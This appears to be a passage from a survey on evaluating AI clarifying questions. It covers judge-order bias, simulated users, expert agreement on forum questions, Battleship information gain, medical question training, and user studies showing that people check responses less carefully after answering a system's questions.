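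Judges can also be sensitive to details unrelated to quality, such as the order of the options. When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini choose the clearer of two descriptions of the same part, it preferred their description to one from an older dataset 98.4% of the time when theirs came first and 66.0% when it came second. This test used descriptions, but comparisons between questions could have the same problem. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the bias, and averaging the results reduces it.

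Comparing two questions directly also avoids having to specify a single right question. Yang and colleagues had both human raters and GPT-5 compare CLAIM with other models, with ties allowed, and the two sets of results followed the same general pattern. Ties were more common against stronger models. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people often found both responses similarly useful when the other model had also asked a reasonable question. Two such questions would have had different similarity scores.

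Siro and colleagues found further reason to doubt that a human-written question is always the best reference. Using search requests from the *ConvAI3* challenge, they compared questions written by people with questions a language model generated at varied temperatures. In open-domain search, which covers any subject, the model's questions improved the retrieval of relevant documents more than the human ones did, with several kinds of search software. If the model's questions were better, they would still have lost points on a similarity score for differing from the human ones.

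Two features of the experiment could have helped the model-written questions. The system filtered out low-quality questions before the comparison, and the questions were answered by a cooperative simulated user who knew what the searcher wanted. A longer or more detailed reply can help a search engine even if the question was ordinary. The result is therefore good evidence that the combination of questions and replies worked well, but weaker evidence about the questions alone.

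### From synthetic requests to real ones

A score can match human judgment on synthetic requests and still be misleading about how well a system would do with people. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had human annotators write the incomplete descriptions and answer the questions, and had engineering design experts do the scoring. The table shows the F1 scores of four models that asked questions. The middle column shows the lowest score each model could have had on the flawed synthetic descriptions, given its overall score and the fact that 1,000 of the 2,469 test descriptions were complete.

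| Model that asks the questions | Synthetic test | Minimum on flawed descriptions | Human-written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained model | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.849 | 0.745 | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.446 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.568 | 0.273 | 0.251 |

All four scores fell, most likely because people leave out or confuse details in ways that the synthetic descriptions didn't reproduce. The complete descriptions in the synthetic test can't account for the whole drop. The way people answered can't either, because the systems asked all their questions before getting any reply. The experts may have scored more strictly than the judge model, but the 96% agreement on synthetic examples makes this unlikely to be the main cause.

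The top two models were the same, and in the same order, on the synthetic test and on human-written descriptions, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from third place on the synthetic test to last on the human-written descriptions. Yuan and colleagues remark that this model almost never asks questions. That fits its score on human-written descriptions but not its 0.671 on the synthetic test, where a system that never asked would score 0.405.

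### Simulated users who know too much

Scores based on results also depend on who answers the question. In DiscoBench, the simulated user has a prepared clue for each ambiguity, chosen because it identifies the right option. Across nine models, agents that searched and then asked completed 93.4% of ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little or no searching. Asking surely helps, but a real user with a hazy memory might not have such a clue to give. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real replies are more varied and less predictable than their simulator's.

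In DiscoBench, the same Gemini model simulates the user and judges each step, which makes some errors harder to detect. If the model fails to recognize a good question, it may both withhold the clue and mark the question as wrong. Using different models for the two jobs would make such errors easier to find.

Yuan and colleagues give their simulated user even more information. It has the complete description of the part, and they assume that a user can correctly answer any clear question. When a system asked for the coordinates of a shifted origin, the simulated user replied "(-19, 0, -100)". Someone with only a rough idea of the part they need may not understand the question. The experiment with human annotators doesn't test whether such a person could answer either, because the annotators had the full description and a picture of the part.

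Testing with a second user simulator is a weak check if both simulators have the same information. Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the simulated user, and their system's scores hardly changed. This shows that the results don't depend on how one model phrases its answers, but both simulators could look up every dimension.

In the restaurant example, if half of all organizers can't answer the allergy question, its recovery drops from 64% to 32% and it falls behind the seating question. An overly helpful simulator can also make a bad question score well. If the simulator answers the question about antibodies with "One guest has a severe nut allergy", or says that no guest has one, that question's recovery rises from zero to 64%.

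Developers can make simulators more realistic by giving them only what a typical user would know and having them say "I don't know" to the rest. Zhao and colleagues make their simulated user somewhat more realistic by having it sometimes give vague or irrelevant replies, or ask for something the system doesn't support. These replies exposed the system accepting "the upcoming summer month" too soon, a phrase a fully cooperative user would never have said.

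### Separating the question from the use of the answer

A system can ask the right question, get the right answer and still fail. Yuan and colleagues found a few cases where their system obtained the missing coordinates but assigned them to the wrong axes, so the final drawing was wrong even though the question wasn't at fault. How the answers were used also mattered in Grand and colleagues' Battleship experiments, where better questions helped Llama-4-Scout about twice as much when a calculation chose its shots as when the model chose them itself.

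Researchers can separate the two skills by holding everything after the question fixed. Toles and colleagues do this most completely. The same small model replies and the same small model answers the trivia question, whichever model asks, so differences in recovery come from the questions. They also record whether each reply was the deleted fact. If it wasn't, the problem lies with the question or the replying model. If it was but the final answer is still wrong, the problem lies with the answering model.

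Yuan and colleagues keep the drawing model fixed when they change the model that asks questions. This matters because the drawing model has a large effect of its own. With their trained model asking the questions, 4.0% of the programs failed to produce a valid shape when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, compared with 0.9% when their own drawing model did. The F1 for the questions was almost identical with both drawing models. But the model that asks the questions also rewrites the description after receiving the answers, so a third model would have to do the rewriting to fully isolate the effect of the questions.

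DiscoBench doesn't hold the later steps fixed, but its two rates have the same denominator. So dividing the right-and-advanced rate by the right-question rate gives the share of right questions after which the agent completed the step. This share is 96% for Claude Opus 4.7 (88.3/92.0) and 82% for MiMo-v2.5-Pro (75.0/91.1). The two models asked the right question about equally often, so most of the difference in their right-and-advanced rates comes from what they did with the answers. The comparison is rough because each model chose when to ask, so one may have asked at harder checkpoints. Starting every model from the same point in the same conversation would remove this problem.

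Scores that depend on a fixed model may reflect that model's particular weaknesses. Toles and colleagues chose a small model partly because it was less likely to have memorized the trivia, but a stronger model might be able to use replies that the small one couldn't. They also trained Llama 3 on its own questions that had obtained the deleted fact, which raised its recovery from 26.9% to 37.2%. Some of that gain could come from learning which wording the replying model responds to, and might disappear with a different replying model.

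Repeating the test with another fixed model helps to detect this. Yuan and colleagues used two drawing models, and with both, the four models that asked questions ranked in the same order by average shape error. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on how one drawing model interprets a description.

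## Do people agree on which questions are useful?

Researchers check automatic scores against human ratings, which only makes sense if people broadly agree about which questions are good. Experts asked to pick the single best question usually pick different ones, but they agree much more about which questions are acceptable.

### Ranking questions on help forums

Some of the early evidence comes from Rao and Daumé, whose 2018 system suggests clarifying questions for posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They imagine a user called Terry who asks for help with environment variables on the operating system Ubuntu but leaves out some details. Another user could ask:

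- "What version of Ubuntu do you have?"
- "What is the make of your wifi card?"
- whether Terry has Ubuntu 14.10 with one exact version of the kernel (the core of the system) and one particular type of processor

Terry can probably answer the first question, and the answer would help. The make of the wifi card probably has nothing to do with the problem. The third question is so specific that the answer is likely to be "no", which would barely narrow down Terry's version.

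The system ranks questions by how useful it expects the answer to be:

Value of question q for post p = Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a)

P(a | p, q) is the probability of answer a, and U(p + a) is how complete the post would be with that answer added. Suppose completeness runs from 0 to 1 and Terry's post starts at 0.3. If there is a 0.9 probability that Terry can name the version, and naming it raises the post to 0.8, the first question is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The wifi question is worth 0.3, because no answer to it improves the post. If the third question has a 5% chance of a "yes" that raises the post to 0.9, and a "no" raises it only to 0.35, it is worth 0.38.

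Rao and Daumé used neural networks to estimate both quantities. They collected 77,097 examples from three computer forums, each with the original post, the first clarifying question in the comments, and the author's answer. For each post, search software found the ten most similar posts in the collection, and the questions under those posts became the candidates. Each post was always its own closest match, so the question someone had actually asked about it was always among the ten.

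During training, the answer to the original question counted as useful and the answers to the other nine candidates counted as useless. Rao and Daumé acknowledge that this labeling is often wrong, because a question from a similar post can be just as good. So they had experts judge the candidates for 500 posts.

### How far the experts agreed

The ten experts all had experience administering Unix-based systems. They worked in pairs, and both members of a pair judged the same 100 posts. For each post, each expert chose the best of ten questions and marked any others that were also valid.

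Rao and Daumé measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when there are few possible verdicts. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), which tests medical AI agents, two annotators judged whether an agent had covered the information it was supposed to give. They agreed on 55 of 60 conversations, or 91.7%, but kappa was only 0.831, because two people who answered yes and no as often as these annotators did would agree about half the time by chance.

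The forum experts' agreement depended heavily on what they had to agree about:

| Judgment | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Which question is best | 0.15 |
| Whether each question is valid | 0.58 |
| Whether one expert's best question is at least valid to the other | 0.87 |

The published results also imply that two experts chose the same best question for about a quarter of the posts. A random pick from the ten candidates matched at least one expert's choice 17.5% of the time, so the two experts named 1.75 different questions per post on average, rather than the 2 they would have named if they had never agreed. With ten candidates, they would agree by chance about 10% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.25 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.17, close to the published 0.15.

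The value of 0.87 shows that experts who preferred different questions usually still thought each other's choices were worth asking.

People can agree perfectly when judging a matter of fact. The annotators in *When Patients Cut In* also checked whether the agent had asked about redness of the eye, and they agreed on all 60 conversations. Checking whether a system asked a particular question is therefore much more reliable than deciding which question it should have asked.

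### Accepting a set of valid questions

A test that uses the original forum question as its only reference would mark many good questions as wrong. At least one of the two experts chose that question as the best for 72% of posts, but both chose it for only 20%. Both considered it valid for 76% of posts, and for the other 24% at least one expert did not.

A fairer test accepts any question from a set that experts consider valid. Rao and Daumé used two such sets, one containing either expert's best question and one containing every question that both experts marked as valid. These are the shares of posts for which each method's top-ranked question was acceptable:

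| Method | Best to either expert | Valid to both experts | Original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.5% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Neural network given the post and question | 21.9% | 31.6% | 15.4% |
| Neural network also given the answer | 25.2% | 34.4% | 20.5% |
| Expected usefulness of the answer | 27.7% | 36.1% | 21.4% |

Ranking by expected usefulness beat the closest alternative by 2.5 percentage points on the first measure, which is 12 or 13 posts out of 500. Adding the answer to the simpler network also improved its results, which supports the idea that a question's usefulness depends on the answer. But all the methods scored far below the 72% that always choosing the original question would have scored.

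The advantage of ranking by expected usefulness may not carry over to new posts. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the neural methods still beat the simpler ones, but the differences among the neural methods were no longer significant. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from recognizing which question belonged to which post, which wouldn't help a system that makes suggestions while Terry is still writing, because there is no original question yet.

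Accepting any question from a set also makes a test easier to pass by luck. On average, 2.6 of the ten candidates were valid to both experts, so random choice succeeded 26.4% of the time. A score of 36% is only about ten percentage points above that. Sets also give adequate and excellent questions the same credit, so they work better for catching bad questions than for comparing good systems. A test could keep some of this distinction by giving more credit to questions that more experts chose as best.

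### People's judgments in a game with known values

Experts might disagree because they judge poorly, or because several questions are about equally good. We can't tell which from a forum post, since nobody knows the true value of each question. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, avoided this problem by using a version of Battleship with three ships on a 36-square grid. The rules allow about 1.6 million boards, so a program can calculate exactly how informative any question is.

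In the first experiment, 40 people saw 18 partly revealed boards and typed one question about each. They could ask anything answerable with a single word, number, coordinate or yes/no. Rothe and colleagues translated the 605 usable questions into short programs and calculated each one's expected information gain (EIG) and "expected savings", the average reduction in mistakes when a player then guesses the colours of the hidden squares. Expected savings is a form of the value of information (VoI), with a one-point penalty for each wrong square.

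A question can score high on one measure and low on the other. Asking for the length of the red ship rules out many boards, so it has a high expected information gain (EIG). But if the player has no idea where the red ship is, knowing its length hardly helps to colour the squares, so the expected savings are low.

People asked sensible questions but rarely the best ones. Only 3% of the questions had an EIG of zero, and they suited their boards, since shuffling the questions among the boards lowered the average EIG. The most common type, asking how long a ship was, made up almost a third of the total. On one board, four people asked where the top left part of the purple ship was. The answer gives the ship's location and can help reveal its size and direction. Rothe and colleagues say they hadn't thought of this question.

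In the second experiment, 45 other people ranked six of these questions for each board. A third experiment with 41 people was similar, but they received the answer to their top-ranked question and could earn money by colouring the squares correctly. The table shows how closely people's behaviour followed each measure, as an average correlation over the 18 boards:

| What people did | Correlation with EIG | Correlation with expected savings |
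|---|---|---|
| How often they asked each of the six questions | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Average rank, without answers | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Average rank, with answers and payment | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Across all the questions in the first experiment, the correlation between how often people asked a question and its expected information gain was 0.16, still very weak. People therefore recognized good questions far better than they produced them. Rothe and colleagues suggest that thinking of a question is harder because the number of possible questions is practically unlimited.

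In Twenty Questions, Choudhury and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language models. The models could write informative questions but were poor at picking them out. People are therefore useful judges of a shortlist that a model has written, at least when they understand the task as well as the human players did.

Although people's judgments correlate with EIG, most people also seem to have considered what they would do with the answer. When Rothe and colleagues modelled each person's choice of top question, expected savings gave the better fit for 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third. In a later study, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found that people also adjusted their judgments to a new goal and to the need for a follow-up question. A model based on superficial features, such as key words, couldn't explain those judgments well.

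### Why averages agree better than individuals

A correlation of 0.89 seems hard to reconcile with the forum experts' kappa of 0.15. One reason is that the correlation uses the average ranking of 45 people, which cancels out much of their individual disagreement. If r is the typical correlation between two people's rankings, a standard formula gives the correlation between the average of n people and the average of a very large group:

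√(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose the correlation between any two people's ratings, r, is only 0.2. The average of two people's ratings would then have a correlation of 0.58 with the large group's average, and the average of 45 people's ratings would have a correlation of 0.96. Averages can therefore correlate highly even when individuals disagree a lot.

Individuals aren't always consistent with themselves. In the second experiment, people ranked the six questions and then immediately chose their favourite, but 26% of the time they didn't choose the one they had just ranked first. Two experts can't be expected to agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier judgment.

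The choice of questions also made agreement easier in the game. Rothe and colleagues selected six questions that differed widely in EIG and popularity, whereas the forum candidates all came from similar posts. On one board where the six questions had similar EIG values, the rankings had almost no correlation with EIG. Much of the experts' disagreement about the best forum question could likewise come from having several good candidates.

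These results are a reason to collect several ratings of each question and average them. With only one or two raters, a small difference between two questions' scores may be due to who happened to rate them.

### Rating questions written by a model

The forum experts chose from a fixed list, but a language model can write questions that aren't on any list, so its questions need new ratings. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) had people rate the questions from a small coding assistant. They trained a model with one billion parameters on 9,969 synthetic examples of vague programming requests and suitable questions. In one example, a user submits an unfinished function for fetching data about a person, and the model asks which data the function should return and what should happen if the request fails.

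Ten undergraduate research assistants with two to four years of coding experience compared the trained model's questions with those of the original model. Each compared ten pairs, for 100 pairs in total, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the original model) to 5 (strongly prefer the trained one), where 3 meant no difference:

| Criterion | Average rating | Preferred the trained model | Preferred it or saw no difference |
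|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and focus on the missing detail | 3.90 | 68% | Not reported |
| How easily the question alone lets someone rewrite the request | 3.55 | 53% | 80% |
| Fit with the purpose of the request | 3.56 | 45% | 87% |

The ratings favour the trained model on all three criteria, most clearly on precision. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper describes the effects as small to medium in one place and large in another. The smaller values fit the reported ratings better.

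Only one person rated each pair, so the study can't show whether another rater would have made the same choice. The 100 ratings come from ten people, so one person with a strong preference for a particular style could affect a tenth of them. Having two people rate some of the same pairs would have shown how much they agreed, with little extra work.

None of the criteria covers whether the user could answer the question. Questions that suggest an answer may even do better on the second criterion, because they make it easiest to rewrite the request before the user has replied.

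### What different judges can know

The research assistants were judging questions about requests that weren't their own. The same is true of most experts and crowd workers, while a user who needs the task done has different information:

| Judge | Can usually assess | Usually has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in the subject | Which missing facts tend to affect the result | What this user wants and is able to answer |
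| Crowd worker | Whether the question is clear and fits the request | What the user wants and which facts matter |
| User who made the request | What they want, whether they can answer, and how much effort it takes | Whether the answer improved the result |

In the restaurant example, someone who books group dinners for a living would see that the allergy question matters more than the seating question. A crowd worker might give both the same rating because both are clear and relevant. Neither knows whether this organizer has any information about the guests' allergies.

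The organizer does know, but may judge the question by its answer. Nine out of ten organizers have no allergic guest, and some may call the allergy question a waste of time. It may still have been the right question, because nobody could have known the answer beforehand. User ratings are therefore most informative when researchers average them over many users, including those for whom the answer made a difference.

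Crowd ratings are cheap to collect in large numbers, but every rater has to guess what a stranger wanted, and averaging the ratings can't make up for that.

Search companies can also observe users without asking them for ratings. *MIMICS* (2020) provides engagement levels from 0 to 10 for clarifying questions shown to real searchers. *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) assumes that higher engagement means a better question. This is a reasonable rough guide because the searchers had a real need, but they click on an option before seeing the results it leads to. Also, someone who ignores the question may have already found what they wanted.

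*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) therefore supplements click data with outside judgments. Three trained annotators assessed the clarifying questions for 2,000 searches, including the quality of the results each answer option led to, although they had to guess what the searcher had in mind.

### Do higher ratings go with better results?

One of the closest comparisons of ratings with results comes from medical questions. In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of questions that a doctor might ask a patient. One version was trained on pairs in which one question was better overall. The other, called ALFA, was trained on pairs that differed in one of six qualities: clarity, focus, answerability, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and avoiding wording that could bias the diagnosis.

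Li and colleagues measured how often an LLM judge preferred each model's questions to those of the untrained model. In a separate test, the models questioned a simulated patient in 302 cases, and a fixed system used the replies to answer a multiple-choice medical question. The table gives the results for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | 3B, questions preferred | 3B, correct answers | 8B, questions preferred | 8B, correct answers |
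|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 73.5% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Imitating questions written by people | 61.0% | 79.0% | 58.2% | 85.1% |
| Pairs that differ in overall quality | 65.9% | 83.8% | 66.1% | 85.8% |
| Pairs that differ in one of six qualities (ALFA) | 65.0% | 87.8% | 65.1% | 88.1% |

Medical experts also compared the questions of the last two 3B models with those of the untrained model. They preferred each trained model's questions 59.4% of the time, even though ALFA led to 12 more correct answers out of 302 than the other trained model. That gap could be partly chance, but the 8B models differed in the same direction.

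Ratings and results agreed when the difference in quality was large. Every trained model beat the untrained one on both measures. But among the trained models, higher ratings poorly predicted better results. With 8B models, switching from imitation to training on pairs that differed in overall quality raised the judge's preference by almost eight percentage points but led to only two more correct answers.

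Li and colleagues report that the model trained on overall quality tended to ask more superficial questions. That would explain the pattern, since a judge who sees one question at a time can't tell what the patient's reply will contribute to the diagnosis.

Darji and Lutellier also had ten research assistants rate the final code in 50 conversations, comparing the trained assistant with one that asked no questions. The raters judged the trained assistant's answers more correct in 66% of cases and never less correct. But a larger language model, rather than a user, had answered the trained assistant's questions. The result supports asking a question over not asking, but it doesn't show that the higher-rated questions led to better code than the original model's questions would have.

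Another problem is that people may rate the questions they answer as useful even when those questions have drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues had two researchers choose the best of three candidate questions for each part of a decision, and participants later rated the chosen questions at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. Participants requested changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% when the assistant asked nothing, so the answers did help the assistant match people's tastes. But participants who had answered questions also accepted more recommendations that broke a stated requirement.

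Asking raters about narrower properties, such as whether a question can be answered, might help. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success on software tasks tended to be higher when a larger share of the questions in a set were answerable, and that this share fell as the number of questions rose. They determined answerability by checking the complete problem report, so it isn't clear whether people could judge it as well from the question alone.

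None of these experiments compares the rating of an individual question with the result of asking it. A direct test would have experts rate a shortlist of questions for each real request, then ask the user one of them at random and measure how well the task turned out. Random choice matters because if the system always asked the top-rated question, there would be no results for the others.

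## How do questions affect the person who answers them?

Answering a clarifying question takes effort, and the answer may be wrong. Answering can also change how carefully people check the system's work afterwards, and ratings of the question don't measure this effect.

### Effort and mistakes

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured how many questions people answer and how often their answers are wrong. Each participant read the description of an Amazon product, which then disappeared. The system tried to find the product by asking whether features were relevant to it, choosing the question that split the probability most evenly. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

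For 53 participants, the system replaced any wrong answers with the correct ones from the product description. For another 48, it used the answers they gave.

| | Correct answers supplied | Participants' own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
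| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

People took six or seven seconds on average to answer a question, so the first group spent roughly 80 seconds answering questions to find a product, and the second group spent roughly 130. The value of information (VoI) calculation often subtracts the same penalty for every question, whether it is the first or the twentieth. The reports of fatigue suggest that later questions may be a greater burden, although the second group may have been tired of seeing the wrong products rather than of answering.

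Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the mistakes, because the share of wrong answers stayed about the same throughout the conversation. People often didn't realize they were wrong. In the first group, 98% said the questions were easy, yet about one answer in six contradicted the product description. A "not sure" button can't catch mistakes that people don't notice. A few questions got a wrong answer almost every time, which suggests their wording was ambiguous. Some participants may also have forgotten the description. Shoppers with a real need might remember more about what they want, but they might not have decided on every detail.

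### What a wrong answer does to the calculation

Wrong answers do the most damage to a system that discards every hypothesis an answer contradicts. If 12.2% of answers are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the right product has a 0.878ⁿ probability of remaining a candidate after n answers. That is 52% after five answers, 27% after ten and 7% after 21. BED-LLM discards candidates in this way, so it would have the same problem with real users.

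*Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, 2021) developed two ways of choosing questions for document search, one that assumes correct answers and one that allows for mistakes. In the second group of the product search experiment, 78.3% of answers were correct and 12.2% were wrong, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. In a system that allows for mistakes, a wrong answer should therefore only divide the odds of the right product against a competitor by 6.4, and a later correct answer that separates the same two products restores those odds.

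Mistakes still slow such a system down. About 13.5% of the "yes" and "no" answers in that group were wrong, and 9.5% of all answers were "not sure". At those rates, a question that splits the probability evenly has an expected information gain (EIG) of (1 − H(0.135)) × 0.905 = 0.39 bits, instead of 1 bit. Even with perfect calculation, the system would need about two and a half times as many questions to become equally certain.

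### Good and poor questions in web search

The quality of a question affects how people search as well as how they answer. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a large user study in which high-quality questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction. Low-quality and middling questions were harmful, and the researchers suggest that showing no question may be better.

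*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with less clear results. Its 89 participants looked for web pages on four subjects, such as the city of Bellevue in Washington state. Some searched without questions, while others saw questions that experts and pilot participants had graded for quality. A high-quality question asked which Bellevue the person meant and listed five places. A medium-quality one asked about Bellevue in Nebraska. A low-quality one was "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

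| Questions shown | Relevant pages found | Session time | Relevant pages per minute | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 67 s | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| Low quality only | 2.17 | 69 s | 1.9 | 3.00 |
| Middling only | 1.58 | 56 s | 1.7 | 3.63 |
| High quality only | 2.96 | 90 s | 2.0 | 3.65 |

People who saw only high-quality questions found the largest number of relevant pages, but neither that number nor their session time differed significantly from those of people who saw no questions. People who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied, even though they found pages slightly faster than people who saw no questions. They may have avoided harm by ignoring the questions. Across the experiment, participants clicked an answer to about a quarter of the low-quality questions and about two-thirds of the others.

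Asking a question after every search seemed to slow people down. In those sessions, which mixed questions of different quality, participants found only 1.2 to 1.4 relevant pages per minute. The researchers conclude that a good question can partly make up for the harm done by an earlier poor one. Their evidence is thin, since average satisfaction was 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 2.97 when a second poor question did.

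### Less checking after answering

In these search experiments, people could see whether the results were right. But an assistant's recommendation can contain mistakes that people find only by checking. In an experiment with 180 participants, Zheng and colleagues tested whether answering questions makes people check less.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Every scenario had three parts, each with one stated requirement and one open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the participant could choose to install it or have someone else do it.

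Half the participants got a response straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, which covered two of the three parts. Each response had about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In the question group, even the faulty responses followed the preferences people had just given. For example, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so that used a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive.

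Participants could either accept a response unchanged or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault without looking anything up.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 s | 55 s |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
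| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the written request named the fault | 38% | 30% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last. On average, people who answered questions spent 32% less time reviewing. The reduction is 23% in the researchers' statistical model, which gives less weight to a few very long reviews. People also reviewed correct responses faster after answering questions, so the difference isn't due only to time spent dealing with faults. They may have read faster because the questions had already introduced the topic.

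### Where people missed the faults

Each person in the question group saw one fault in a part a question had covered and one in the part no question had covered. Each fault appeared equally often in covered and uncovered parts, so the comparison doesn't depend on some faults being easier to spot.

| Location of the fault | Response accepted unchanged | Fault named in a request |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 39% | 38% |
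| Part without a question | 43% | 37% |
| Part covered by a question | 60% | 23% |

When the fault was in the part without a question, people did about as well as those who had answered no questions. Nearly all the extra acceptance was in the parts they had been asked about. In the restaurant example, suppose the organizer says the table must be step-free, and the system asks, "Would you like to sit indoors or outdoors?" If the organizer says "outdoors", the system might suggest a terrace at the top of a staircase. The organizer sees that the system followed the answer, and may not check for steps.

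Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a part of the decision is settled once they have discussed it. Or a paragraph that matches their stated preference may look right at a glance, whereas the paragraph on the part they weren't asked about followed a randomly chosen option. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every answer also shaped the response. A further experiment could separate them by tailoring some responses to preferences that people had given in a survey weeks earlier.

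Some of the rise in accepted faulty responses may come from a better match with people's tastes rather than from more missed faults. The group that was asked no questions got responses that followed a random option for all three preferences, which is probably why it requested more changes based on personal preference.

The share of requests that name the fault is a more direct measure of checking. On this measure, the difference between the two groups (38% compared with 30%) could be due to chance, but the difference within the question group (37% compared with 23%) is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people check less in the parts a question covers than that they miss more faults overall.

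### Weighing the benefit against the harm

People who answered questions accepted both correct and faulty responses more often. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People became more willing to accept any response, with no clear change in how well they told good responses from bad ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common and how serious the faults are. Suppose that 10 of every 100 responses are faulty. At the rates in the experiment, people would accept 3.9 of the faulty responses without questions and 5.2 with them. They would request changes to about 35 correct responses without questions and about 22 with them. With questions, then, people would accept 1.3 more faulty responses and request 13.5 fewer unnecessary revisions. The questions are worth asking if an accepted fault is less than about ten times as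 bad as an unnecessary revision, which is the case for a table on the wrong side of the restaurant but not for a missed nut allergy.

This calculation leaves out the main purpose of a clarifying question, which is to improve the response. Questions couldn't prevent faults in the experiment because the researchers had fixed the number of faults in advance. If a real system's questions reduced faulty responses by more than a quarter, people would accept fewer faulty responses in total, even at the higher acceptance rate of 52% (0.75 × 52% = 39%).

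The results may also differ outside the experiment. The responses were short and prepared in advance, and participants didn't have to buy the lock or live in the apartment. They might have checked more carefully with their own money at stake. On the other hand, two-thirds of the responses were faulty, which could have made people more suspicious than they would be of an assistant that is usually right. Everyone in the question group answered exactly two questions, each with two options, so the experiment doesn't show how open questions or longer conversations would affect people.

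The faults in the main experiment were also of a kind that people can find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the response's sources. Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment for this reason, so the results don't show whether questions make people more likely to miss such errors.

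They suggest that a system should run extra checks on the parts it has asked about, since users are least likely to catch its mistakes there. It could also show which requirements it has checked, or prompt the user to check the plan against a specific requirement. For the restaurant, it might say, "The terrace is up a flight of stairs. Does that work for everyone?" The experiment didn't test any of these ideas, and asking another question would take more of the user's time.

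### Satisfaction as a measure of quality

Participants who answered questions felt better understood by the assistant than the other group did (5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9). They were also more satisfied (5.3 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants who answered questions also spent less time reviewing responses and accepted more faulty ones, so neither satisfaction nor a feeling of being understood is enough to show that a question was good.

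Rahmani and colleagues trained software to predict user satisfaction from features of a clarifying question, such as its length and emotional tone. A developer who used such an automatic score to choose questions could end up with ones that reassure people without improving the result.

Satisfaction still helps detect failures that users can see. In the product search experiment by Zou and colleagues, the share of people who found the system helpful was 18 percentage points lower when their own mistakes could worsen its results. Those users knew which product they wanted and could see that it hadn't appeared. A participant who overlooked the two-week delivery time had no such sign of a problem.

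Asking people about their own checking doesn't show how well they find faults. Of the 180 participants in the experiment with planted faults, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI, but participants named only about a third of the faults. When people said afterwards that they had noticed a specific fault, they had still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

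To measure more directly how well people check responses, researchers can plant known faults, as Zheng and colleagues did, and report separately how often people accept correct and faulty responses. For real requests, they can judge the final result the user accepts, after any corrections. A question then scores higher if it improves the response, and lower if it leads the user to miss faults they would otherwise have caught.
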